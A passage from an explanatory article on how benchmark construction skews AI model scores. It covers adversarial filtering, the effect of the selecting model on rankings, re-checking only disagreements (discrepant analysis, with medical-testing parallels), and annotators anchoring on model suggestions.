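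Scores have since risen much further. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. On Phan and colleagues' 2,500 questions, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search and code, so scores with and without tools aren't comparable.

Very little of this rise can be a rebound from bad luck in the screening, because the scores of 2.7% to 8.0% already come from rerunning the screening models. Some of the rise could be leakage, since developers have had access to the questions since their release, and the *Nature* version lists later models separately for that reason. Most of it is probably real improvement on questions that the models of 2024 couldn't answer. As in the worked example, the same improvement would look smaller if measured on every question that contributors tried. Some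 of the 2,500 questions also have wrong labels, which limit how high any model should score.

### HealthBench Hard

*HealthBench*, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how well models respond in realistic conversations about health. Its harder subset, HealthBench Hard, lets us compare the same model's scores before and after selection. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the subset as 1,000 examples selected for difficulty, on which leading models scored below 32%. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes it as examples that were especially difficult for the leading models of the time, with average scores often near zero. Neither description names the models whose low scores were used to select the examples.

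OpenAI has published both scores for seven of its own models.

| Model | Full HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 32.0 |
| o3-mini | 37.8% | 4.0% | 33.8 |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 33.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% | 31.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% | 32.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 27.6 |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 28.2 |

GPT-4o could score 0.0% even if some of its answers had value, because the grading criteria can take points away as well as award them. If its average was negative and OpenAI reported it as zero, its score actually fell by more than 32 points.

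The two gpt-oss models are the most informative because they are very unlikely to have helped select the hard examples. OpenAI released them in August 2025, three months after the benchmark. Their scores still fell by about 28 and 32 points on the Hard subset. gpt-oss-120b is about 2 points behind the older o3 on both the full benchmark and the Hard subset. gpt-oss-20b is almost level with the older o1 on the full benchmark and leads it by about 3 points on the Hard subset.

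So if o3 and o1 were among the selecting models, the penalty for being scored on their own failures was probably small, perhaps 1 point for o3 and 2 for o1. A small penalty is plausible if the builders averaged the scores of several models, because one model's bad luck on an example would have had little effect on whether it was kept. If o3 and o1 weren't among the selecting models, the comparison can't measure that penalty.

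Scores also fall by about 30 points for models that were not used in the selection. The more complex and ambiguous medical cases in the subset probably account for much of this fall. But all seven models come from OpenAI, and models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes. If OpenAI's models were used to select the examples, the subset may contain cases that are hard for OpenAI's models in particular, and the gpt-oss models would lose points on those too. Testing models from other companies on both sets would help show how much of the fall comes from cases that are hard for any model.

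## Does the choice of selecting model change how other models rank?

Benchmark builders can leave the selecting model off the leaderboard, but models that share its errors still lose points, so the comparison between the remaining models may be unfair. The next model from the same company is a likely example.

Suppose two models, A and B, take no part in the selection. Each always gets 500 of the pool's 1,000 items right. On each of its other 500, A has a 50% chance and B has a 40% chance, so A's accuracy is 75% and B's is 70%. The items that are hard for A are unrelated to those that are hard for B. The builders select items using an older relative of either A or B. This older model has 70% accuracy, and the same items are hard for it as for its relative. The builders keep the 300 or so items it fails.

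| Selecting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole pool) | 75% | 70% |
| Older relative of A | 50% | 70% |
| Older relative of B | 75% | 40% |

When a model related to A selects the items, all 300 are hard for A but only about 150 are hard for B. B leads by 20 points, although it scores 5 points lower than A on the pool. When a model related to B selects them, A leads by 35 points.

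Real models' errors overlap less neatly, so the swings should be smaller. It can also be hard to tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. If one of these models had selected the items, a builder who excluded only that company's models would have left the other on the leaderboard.

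### One filter, 18 selecting models

The most thorough test of this problem dates from 2021, when language models were far smaller. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen, Huang and Bowman ran the same filter with 18 different selecting models and compared the resulting rankings.

The filter, called AFLite, is a variant of adversarial filtering. It doesn't use the selecting model's answers directly. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, known as a representation, before it produces an answer. AFLite removes the items whose labels a simple classifier can predict from those numbers. On MNLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, the procedure was as follows:

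1. Train the selecting model on 10% of the training items, then use it to compute a representation of each remaining training item and each test item.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict labels from the representations, each on a different random sample of 50,000 training items.
3. Have each classifier predict the labels of all the test items, and of the training items outside its own sample.
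4. Remove every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers got right, along with up to 10,000 of the most predictable training items.
5. Repeat from step 2 with what is left, and stop when a round removes fewer than 10,000 training items or the training set reaches its target size.

The original AFLite filtered a whole dataset before it was split into training and test items. Phang and colleagues changed it so that test items never helped train the classifiers. For most selecting models, the first round of filtering removed more than half of the test items.

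The 18 models ranged from a MiniBERTa with about 45 million parameters to the largest DeBERTa, with about 1.5 billion. Besides MNLI, the researchers used SNLI, which poses the same kind of problem, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They trained a separate copy of each model on the full training data and scored it on every filtered test, averaging over several runs.

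Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI items. On the items that remained after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. Stronger selecting models generally produced harder tests on all four datasets, but on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA most models stayed well above chance.

The models' ranking depended on which model the filter used. The ranking changed most on MNLI and SNLI when the selecting model was strong. On the two common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

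### Chance or shared errors?

Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the filter may leave items so hard that every model is close to guessing. With the strongest filters on MNLI and SNLI, all the scores fell between about 35% and 45%, close enough together that a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 18 models are spread evenly over 10 points, so neighbours are about 0.6 points apart, and that the filter leaves 1,000 items. If two neighbours each score about 40% and make independent errors, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.2 points. They would often swap places even if the filter favoured neither, and a larger set of equally hard items would put them back in order.

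But when the selecting model and the scored model came from the same pretrained model, the scored model almost always ranked lower on the filtered test than on the full test, often by several places, and it never ranked higher in any of the four datasets. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom. Chance doesn't explain this pattern, because noise would have moved models in the middle of the table up about as often as down.

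Phang and colleagues trained the scored copy separately from the one that supplied the representations, so the scored copy was penalized for being closely related to the selecting model. Leaving the selecting copy off the leaderboard wouldn't have removed this penalty.

The weakest models, the MiniBERTas and the smaller BERT, instead did slightly better on three of the four datasets as the selecting model got stronger. One explanation is that weak models rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a statement follows from a passage if it repeats the passage's words. A filter built on a weak model keeps the items on which these shortcuts fail. A strong model gets many of those items right, so a filter built on it removes them. If so, a selecting model can disadvantage a whole class of models even when none of them is related to it.

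The filter also kept the items that people disagreed about. Five people judged each MNLI item, and the dataset included only items on which at least three agreed, so at least 60% of the individual judgments had to match the label. The actual share was 88.5% on the full test, 87.2% after filtering with the weakest model and 73.2% after filtering with the strongest. The models' ranking therefore depends heavily on contested items, where a model can lose a place by giving the answer that two annotators chose instead of the one that three chose.

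### Bowman's case against these test sets

Sam Bowman, one of the paper's authors, went further in a 2022 talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He discusses datasets made up entirely of examples that a specific system fails. He thinks they are useful for training models, for studying a model's weaknesses and perhaps for comparing the robustness of a known set of models, but he calls them "unfixably broken" as benchmarks.

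Bowman's first objection concerns relative ability. A leaderboard should rank models by how well they do the task, but the targeted model gets 0% by design and sufficiently similar models get low scores. He calls these patterns ranking artifacts because anyone who knows which model the builders targeted can predict them without knowing how good the models are.

He also argues that the scores don't measure absolute ability. Builders can push any system to 0% if it makes errors or debatable judgments on some possible inputs. The same is true of people. A physician who knows the CURB-65 scale well but wrongly believes that the point for age starts at 70 would score 0% on a test containing only patients for whom that belief changes the answer. The score would be almost useless for estimating how often the physician gets the scale wrong in practice.

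Bowman adds that a test like this will never look too easy, so people may not notice that its items don't represent the task. People may also read a low score as proof that language models don't work. He worries that such claims make it harder for researchers to prepare for the effects of systems that do work. He would rather have careful workers collect a representative sample of the task and check it thoroughly, even if the test has to be smaller.

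The argument about absolute scores is very hard to rebut when a benchmark contains only cases that one model failed. The argument about relative scores depends on how much the models' errors overlap, which varies between benchmarks.

### The replies

One response is to keep changing the selecting model. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets people continuously write items against a model in the loop. One argument for it is that fixed benchmarks quickly become too easy. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023), cite Dynabench's figures that models took 15 years to surpass people at recognising handwritten digits in MNIST, but only one year on GLUE, a set of language tasks. If builders replace the selecting model whenever a better one appears, no single model's mistakes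 shape the benchmark for long. But within each round, models that resemble the current selecting model still lose points.

Another reply is that better models often still score higher. Phang and colleagues also tested their models on *Adversarial NLI* and on the questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected. These sets were harder for all the models, but the stronger ones still did relatively better. The exception was again RoBERTa, on the rounds of *Adversarial NLI* that writers had designed to fool it. Phang and colleagues had only a few such datasets to examine and drew no firm conclusion.

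*Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) compared a set of difficult texts with a random selection. The difficult texts separated the models more clearly and ranked them more like the full collection than the random selection did. This is good evidence that difficulty itself needn't distort a ranking. It doesn't directly address Bowman's case, because he objects to items chosen because a particular model fails them.

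Mehrbakhsh and colleagues offer a way to recover absolute scores. They coined the term "adversarial benchmark contamination" for the bias that arises when builders choose test items because earlier systems failed them, and then use those items to develop and evaluate new systems. Despite the name, this is a selection effect and not leakage. Their method starts from the fact that accuracy is a weighted average:

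accuracy = sum over difficulty levels of (share of items at that level × accuracy at that level)

Suppose half the pool is easy and half is hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy on the pool is 70%. On a test with 20% easy items and 80% hard ones, it would score 58%. Anyone who knows the original shares can weight the two accuracies by them and get 70% again.

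The researchers tried this on sets of images, measuring difficulty by the average error of many earlier systems. They trained one network on a version of CIFAR-10 with extra hard images, and it scored 69.1% on test images with the same mix. Reweighting gave an estimate of 76.4% for the original mix, on which the network scored 76.7%.

The method works only if the selected items at each difficulty level are typical of all the items at that level. In another test, the researchers chose equal numbers of hard clothing images from each class, which changed the kinds of images at each level. The method estimated a score of 78.8%, but the measured score was 75.0%.

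Keeping only the items that one model failed violates the condition more seriously. Among items that half of all models get right, the builders would keep only those the selecting model got wrong. Reweighting can correct for the larger share of hard items, but it doesn't remove the penalty for sharing the selecting model's mistakes.

### How large is the effect with recent models?

Benchmark builders have begun to check for this penalty by repeating the selection without one of the models. *OpenTWBench*, a set of questions about Taiwan, started with 2,665 items, and its builders published the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) repeated the selection with six of the models and tested the seventh on the items this selected. It also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which had taken no part in the selection. That model scored 72.0% on all the items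 and 59.0% on the published ones, while the average of the seven selecting models fell from 73.2% to 57.9%.

The outside model thus went from about 1 point below the average to about 1 point above it. Its scores imply that it got about 918 of the 969 removed items right. The filter removed these items because all seven selecting models got them right, so it deleted about 50 of the outside model's mistakes and none of theirs. A shift of 2 points could reorder models that have nearly equal scores, but it wouldn't hide a large difference in ability.

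The penalty can extend to other models from the same company as a selecting model. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used a panel of models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek to choose grammar items. To check for the effect, the benchmark's builders scored each company's models only on items that at least two panel models from the other four companies got wrong. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, Meta's models gained 0.12 on these items, and those of DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07 each. The effect persisted when the builders left the Meta and DeepSeek panel models, which were also on the leaderboard, out of the averages.

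Other studies have found little or no effect of this kind. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a model writes questions and then refines them to draw out biased answers. Models were no more likely to give such answers when the questions came from a model in their own family. *RankLLM* (2026) examined the mistakes of 30 models on 35,550 questions. A single family accounted for more than 90% of the difficulty score on only 246 questions (0.69%), none of which was among the 1,000 hardest. But 90% is a very high threshold. A family could account for half of the difficulty on many questions, enough to lower its rank, without exceeding 90% on any of them.

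The choice of selecting model matters more when a company's benchmark is used to compare its models with those of its rivals. HealthBench Professional, the successor to OpenAI's *HealthBench*, has 525 cases in which a model must reply to a clinician. *InclusionMed* (2026) used it as one of five tests to compare 22 models from 11 families. Among the ten models with the best overall results, either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol came first in each of the six named clinical specialties and each of the six types of medical expertise. On PhysicianBench, a test of work with electronic health records, these two OpenAI models scored 46% and 40%, below the ten models' median of 50%.

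As with HealthBench Hard, newer OpenAI models may lose points if the builders chose cases that earlier OpenAI models handled badly, and their lead on HealthBench Professional would then understate how well they answer clinicians. But OpenAI may also have trained its models to give the kind of answer that scores well on its benchmarks, which would exaggerate the lead. The contrast with PhysicianBench can't show whether the lead is understated or exaggerated, because that test requires a model to carry out tasks in a records system as well as reason about patients.

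### Rebuilding a benchmark with different models

AutoBaxBench has 40 tasks that ask a model to write the server code for a web application. To create it, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (*AUTOBAXBUILDER*, 2026) used GPT-5 to write the tasks, the tests of whether the code works and the attacks that check whether it is secure. Sample solutions from Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 Coder and GPT-5 itself helped to refine the tests.

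The researchers then made another 40 tasks with a completely different set of models. Gemini 3 Pro took GPT-5's role and wrote the sample solutions with Llama 3.3 70B, Codestral and Grok 4. The researchers tested all eight models that had helped build either version of the benchmark on both versions, along with six models that had helped with neither.

The two rankings were very similar. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the two orders are unrelated, was 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was also secure. With 14 models, a typical model therefore moved one or two places.

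To check for favouritism, von Arx and colleagues used the six outside models to estimate how scores on one version should translate into scores on the other, allowing for any difference in difficulty. Neither group of builders did systematically better than expected on its own tasks.

This is a better test than comparing a family's average with everyone else's, as *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) does for another set of model-written benchmarks. There, Claude models scored 2 points higher than other models on the benchmark that a Claude model generated, while GPT and Gemini models scored slightly lower than others on theirs. The paper treats these differences as close to zero. But the gap can also reflect how good the family is, so a strong family could score above average on its own benchmark even if the benchmark put it at a disadvantage.

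The AutoBaxBench check also has a weakness, because its six outside models all come from the same companies as some of the builders. They are two other Claude models, an older Gemini, GPT-4o and two older Qwen models. If a model's role as builder helped its whole family, the baseline would include part of that gain. And with only four builders on each side, the check could easily miss an advantage of a few points.

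Even so, these stable rankings differ sharply from those that Phang and colleagues found. The main reason is probably that AutoBaxBench doesn't use a model's failure on a task as a reason to keep it. Its builders discard a task if none of the refined sample solutions passes all the tests, which if anything favours tasks that the builders can solve. The experiment shows that different models can write benchmarks that agree, but not that two benchmarks would agree if each contained only the tasks that one of those models got wrong.

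Running the code also removes a common source of bias in favour of the model that builds a test. *Silencer* (2025) found that models score too highly on benchmarks they generate, and traced this to the questions' style, their subject matter and wrong labels. Wrong labels mattered most, because a model tends to repeat its labelling mistakes when it takes the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), models wrote translation tests and graded the results, and each model ranked itself higher than the other models ranked it. In AutoBaxBench, an attack on the finished program either succeeds or fails. GPT-5 could still misread a task in the same way when writing a test and when answering it, but von Arx and colleagues check each attack against one version of the program that has the flaw and one that doesn't.

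Finally, the models in this comparison differ widely in ability. When von Arx and colleagues ran ten of them on tasks from an earlier, human-written benchmark, the share of working programs ranged from 5% for the weakest to 81% for the strongest. A bias of a few points can do little to change a ranking with gaps that large. On the filtered MNLI, where 18 models scored within 10 points of each other, the same bias could move a model past several others.

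## What happens when only the disagreements between model and label are re-checked?

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the labels are correct, but in practice some are wrong. Benchmark builders often look for these errors by disagreement sampling, in which an expert settles every item where a strong model and the label differ. They then score the same model against the revised labels. This seems a good use of the expert's time, because at least one of two differing answers must be wrong.

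But re-checking only the disagreements tends to inflate the model's score, even if the expert makes no mistakes and never sees the model's answer. When the model and the label are wrong in the same way, they agree, so nobody reviews the item and the model keeps credit for a wrong answer. This happens to the pneumonia item if the labeller and the model both leave out the point for age and give 2.

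### A benchmark of 1,000 yes/no items

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no items, and someone who knows every true answer sorts them as follows.

| | Items | Do the model and the label agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | Yes |
| Both wrong | 60 | Yes |
| Only the model right | 40 | No |
| Only the label right | 140 | No |

The model is right on 800 items, so its true accuracy is 80%. It agrees with the label on 820, so before any review it scores 82%. Label errors explain the difference, since the 60 items on which the model and the label are both wrong raise the score and the 40 on which only the model is right lower it.

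The builders now send the 180 disagreements to a perfect adjudicator, who corrects 40 labels and confirms 140. The model agrees with 860 of the revised labels and scores 86%. The labels have improved, from 90% correct to 94%, but the score has moved from 2 points above the truth to 6 points above it. The review removed the label errors that were lowering the score and left the ones that were raising it. In general,

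score after perfect review = true accuracy + share of items on which the model and the label make the same mistake

The review can also bring the score closer to the model's true accuracy, which happens when the model exposes more than twice as many label errors as it shares. If the model's errors were independent of the labellers', it would share only about 20 of the 100 label errors and expose the other 80. Its score would then rise from 74% before the review to 82% after it, against a true accuracy of 80%. The example assumes more overlap than that, which is plausible if the same cases mislead both people and models, or if a similar model drafted the labels.

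A less careful adjudicator can leave the benchmark with more wrong labels than it had before the review. Suppose the adjudicator corrects the same 40 labels but also wrongly accepts the model's answer on half of the 140 items where the label was right, perhaps because the model gave a persuasive explanation. The model now scores 93%, and the benchmark has 130 wrong labels (the 60 that nobody reviewed and 70 new ones), up from 100.

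Builders might instead release only the 180 contested items, as a harder test. The model scores 22% on them with the perfect adjudicator (40/180) and 61% with the lenient one (110/180). It would score 0% against the original labels. The shared errors don't affect these scores because the set excludes them, but the score now depends heavily on the adjudicator.

The revised labels affect other models too. Suppose a second model is also 80% accurate, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first model or the labels.

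| Labels | Wrong labels | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 82% | 74% |
| After perfect review of disagreements | 60 | 86% | 76% |
| After lenient review of disagreements | 130 | 93% | 72% |
| All correct | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The second model loses points whenever it gives the right answer to an item with a wrong label. Perfect review raises both scores but widens the gap between two equally good models from 8 points to about 10. Lenient review widens it to about 21 points, because the labels now include 70 more of the first model's mistakes.

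### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers argued over this procedure in the 1990s, under the name discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They were evaluating new tests that detect a microbe's genetic material. For chlamydia, the usual reference was cell culture, which means trying to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. Culture misses some infections, and a comparison with culture would count these as false alarms if a better test found them. To avoid penalizing the new test in this way, researchers ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed, and corrected the reference result whenever the third test contradicted it.

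Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that this method overestimates both sensitivity (the share of infected people a test detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people it correctly clears). The bias remains even when the third test is perfect, and Hadgu concluded that researchers should not use the method to evaluate a diagnostic test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convened its expert panels in 1998 to discuss how to handle such disagreements. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against discrepant resolution, calling it "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes what the agency expects to see when manufacturers apply to sell a test.

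In an invented example, 51 of 220 people have a condition. A new test and an older one agree on 211 people and disagree on nine. A perfect third test of those nine people shows that the new test was right about eight. Correcting the older test's results for those eight raises the agreement from 211 to 219. But among the 211 people on whom the tests first agreed, both missed the condition in six and wrongly reported it in one, so the new test was right about 212 people.

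| New test | Compared with the older test | After correcting the disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| People with the condition | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| People without the condition | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

The error is largest among people with the condition. In the corrected results, the new test appears to miss one case in 46, but it actually misses seven in 51. The overall figure shows little of this error because most of the people tested are healthy.

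The FDA also points out that correcting the disagreements can never lower the agreement, because every reviewed case starts as a disagreement and either stays one or becomes an agreement. In the 1,000-item example, an adjudicator who tossed a coin for each of the 180 contested items would side with the model on about 90, raising the model's score to about 91% even though about 150 labels would be wrong.

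Perfect review of the disagreements shows which of the two sources is more accurate. In the 1,000-item example, the label is right in 140 of the 180 disagreements and the model in 40, so the labels are right on 100 more items and their accuracy is 10 percentage points higher. The review can't show whether the labels are 90% accurate and the model 80%, or the labels 96% and the model 86%, because it doesn't count the items that both got wrong.

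### The case for the method

Hadgu's critics reasonably replied that leaving an imperfect reference uncorrected can be worse. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) compared the two approaches for the chlamydia tests and found that discrepant analysis biased specificity only slightly, generally less than relying on culture did. The sensitivity estimates were less dependable because they changed greatly if culture was even very slightly less than perfectly specific.

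An invented example shows why such a small difference matters. Suppose 100 of 2,000 people are infected, and culture detects 70 of them. The new test detects 63 of those 70 and 27 of the 30 that culture missed, for a total of 90, and gives no false alarms. Judged against culture, it appears to give 27 false alarms and have a specificity of 98.6%. A perfect third test shows that all 27 people are infected, which raises the specificity estimate to the true value of 100%. The estimated sensitivity is 90 out of 97, or 93%, slightly above the true 90%, because the three infected people whom both tests missed are not counted.

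Now suppose culture also gives a false positive for 1% of the 1,900 uninfected people. The new test is correctly negative for these 19. In the version of discrepant analysis that the 1998 paper examined, laboratories retest only samples that are positive on the new test and negative on culture, so the 19 count as infections that the new test missed. Its estimated sensitivity falls to 90 out of 116, or 78%. The bias is now downward, although culture alone would have given an even lower estimate of 71%.

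Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is. Its size and direction depend on the accuracy of all three tests and on the share of samples that are abnormal. For the estimate of sensitivity, that share matters most when it is low, because a few unreviewed errors can then be a large fraction of the abnormal samples.

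*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) takes a position between the two sides, showing that the corrected figures are always higher than the uncorrected ones but not always further from the truth. It also cites a hypothetical case in which errors in the reference make a test that detects 98% of infections appear to detect only 67%. When the error is that large, even a biased correction can bring the figure closer to the truth. But a researcher can't tell from the disagreements alone whether the correction has helped.

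### How the method works in practice today

Statisticians largely reject the method of re-checking only the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, describes it as typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Laboratories still use it. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues (2026) compared a new test for respiratory viruses with an established one on 2,000 swabs. For four important viruses, they ran a third test wherever the first two disagreed and took the majority result as the consensus.

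The new and established tests gave different results for the COVID-19 virus on 29 swabs. The third test matched the new test on 16 of these and the established one on 13, close to an even split. Even so, the new test matched 94.0% of the positive results in the consensus, up from 88.3% of those from the established test. For influenza A, the figure rose from 92.0% to 98.6%. Pryce and colleagues publish the figures from both before and after the retesting.

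The first two tests both found no COVID-19 virus on 1,888 of the swabs, and the third test was not run on them. If 1% of these swabs had contained the virus, the new test would have detected 94 of 119 positive swabs, or 79%, instead of 94 of 100. The true share is probably much lower than 1% because both tests are sensitive, but only retesting some of these swabs could confirm that.

The consensus may also have been wrong about some of the disagreements. On 14 swabs, only the new test had found influenza A, so the majority vote counted these results as false positives. When Pryce and colleagues sequenced the genetic material that the new test had amplified, they found influenza A in all 14. The amounts were at the new test's detection limit, and nearly all the swabs they retested with it came back negative. A third test can therefore count against the new test as well as for it, particularly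 when the third test is less sensitive.

Re-checking only the disagreements can also fail to resolve them. The *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 disagreements and left 34 unresolved. The test's agreement on positive results still rose to 95.3%. Some researchers now investigate the disagreements but leave the main results unchanged, as in the *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*.

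The third test should also be independent of the first two. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods* reviewed ten accuracy studies of a stomach-infection test. Four of them re-checked the disagreements, but with tests that were not independent enough. An AI benchmark has the same weakness if a second model is used to resolve disagreements between the first model and the label. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to share wrong answers, so the second model would often repeat the first model's mistakes.

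### AI benchmarks revised in this way

Ye and colleagues' 2025 revision of MedCalc-Bench closely resembles discrepant analysis, because they chose items for physicians to check by ranking them on the gap between the old label and their agent's answer. If the label and the answer share a mistake, the gap is zero and the item ranks last. Blinding the physicians guards against the lenient adjudication in the worked example but does not help find shared mistakes.

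Ye and colleagues require most of the agent's runs to agree. This removes answers that vary by chance, but an agent that consistently misreads a scoring rule would still pass. If the original label contains the same misreading, the old and new labels match and the item looks sound. Another Gemini model later tested on the item may well repeat the mistake and get credit for it, while a model that applies the scoring rule correctly loses a point.

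The 2025 benchmark of teaching knowledge used 36 models instead of one to find suspect questions. With a large group, one model's peculiar mistakes are less likely to determine which labels people check. But when most of the models make the same mistake as the label, the question looks easy and people don't check it.

These builders dropped the faulty questions instead of correcting them, which also raises scores. If the builders in the 1,000-item example drop the 40 items whose labels proved wrong on re-checking, 960 items remain. The model agrees with the label on 820 of these, so it scores 85%, but it is right on only 760, or 79%.

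Neither project randomly sampled the items on which models and labels agree, so neither can show how many mistakes the models and labels share. The physicians' review of MedCalc-Bench can still show which set of labels is more reliable where the two sets differ, and the inspection of the teaching questions did find real faults. Both benchmarks may well be better as a result. But a higher score on the revised version is not good evidence that a model is more accurate than its old score suggested.

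### Checking a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to have the adjudicator also review some of the items on which the model and the label agree. Hawkins and colleagues credit the idea to a 1998 proposal by Meier and work out the statistics. In their invented example, a new test and an imperfect reference agree on 2,200 of 3,000 specimens, or 73%. They apply a perfect third test to 200 specimens from each of the four possible combinations of results. Of the 200 that were positive on both the new test and the reference, 190 are truly positive, and of the 200 that were negative on both, 170 are truly negative.

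Scaling this up to all 2,200 agreements gives about 150 specimens on which both tests are wrong. The new test's estimated accuracy is then 82%, whereas correcting only the disagreements would have given 87%. The method used 800 of the expensive third tests. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that measuring the new test's sensitivity with the same precision, but without the reference, would have taken about 1,450.

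Suppose the adjudicator reviews all 180 disagreements in the 1,000-item benchmark and a random 200 of the 820 agreements. In a typical sample, the model and label are both wrong on about 15 of the 200. Each sampled item represents 4.1 agreements, so the 185 on which both are right represent about 759 items. Adding the 40 disagreements on which the model was right gives an estimated accuracy of 799 out of 1,000, or 80%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, and the adjudicator has reviewed 380 items instead of 1,000.

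The weighting is essential. If the builders only correct the 15 wrong labels they found and score the model on all 1,000 items as usual, it gets 845 right, or 84.5%. About 45 shared errors remain among the agreements that nobody reviewed. The FDA accepts designs that retest all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, but warns that the ordinary formulas give biased results for such designs.

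Checking only a small sample of the agreements leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the adjudicator reviews 50 agreements and finds no errors, up to about 6% of the agreements could still be wrong, using the usual 95% confidence limit. In a benchmark with 820 agreements, that is nearly 50 items, enough to inflate the score by almost 5 points.

Builders who mainly want to repair the labels could use a second model to choose which agreements to review. A second model with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree with about 200 of the 820 agreements, the same number as in the random sample. Those 200 would include about 48 of the 60 shared errors, compared with 15 in the random sample. The first model's score on the corrected labels would be about 81%. But real models' errors overlap, so a second model would find fewer of the shared errors. To estimate how many it had missed, builders would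 need to review a random sample of the items on which both models agree with the label.

All of this depends on an adjudicator who can recognise the right answer. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say further research is needed on whether sampling the agreements removes enough of the bias when the third test is imperfect. A physician who also forgets the point for age would approve the label of 2 on the pneumonia item, however the item was chosen for review.

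## Do annotators who see the model's answer favour it?

A physician who knows the CURB-65 scale well may still record 2 for the pneumonia item if the model's answer of 2 is already on the screen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this effect anchoring in 1974, after showing that even an uninformative number can shift people's estimates. Anchoring raises the model's benchmark score because the label now matches the answer the model will probably give again when tested.

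To measure the effect, researchers need labels for the same items from people who saw the model's suggestions and from people who didn't.

### An experiment with 410 annotators

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Most of the work used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism", and could give a quote several or none. Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

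A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. One group saw them as a list under the quote, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted in the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues then repeated the test of the plain list with suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1 70B.

They scored each model with F1, which measures how well two sets of choices overlap. For a single label,

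F1 = 2 × (quotes to which both the model and people gave the label) ÷ (quotes to which the model gave it + quotes to which people gave it)

If the model gives a label to 25 quotes, people give it to 15, and 10 quotes get it from both, F1 is (2 × 10) ÷ (25 + 15), or .50. Quotes that get the label from neither don't count, so a model can't score well on a rare label just by never using it.

GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was .47 against the control group's labels and .79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's rose from .44 to .79. The models' suggestions were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from the human labels.

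The share of suggested labels that people also chose shows how strongly they followed the models.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | GPT-4's labels, not shown | GPT-4's labels, shown | Llama's labels, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions. Telling people that the labels came from an AI therefore made little difference. Highlighting the labels in advance had the strongest effect on unanimity, with all five annotators choosing the same 38% of the suggested labels.

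Annotators took longer when they saw suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per quote without help, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 or 79 with GPT-4's list. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time. They felt more confident about the task, but did no better or worse on the questions that checked whether they understood it.

The suggestions could also change the findings of a study that used the labels. Without help, annotators found four quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, but with GPT-4's list they found 19.

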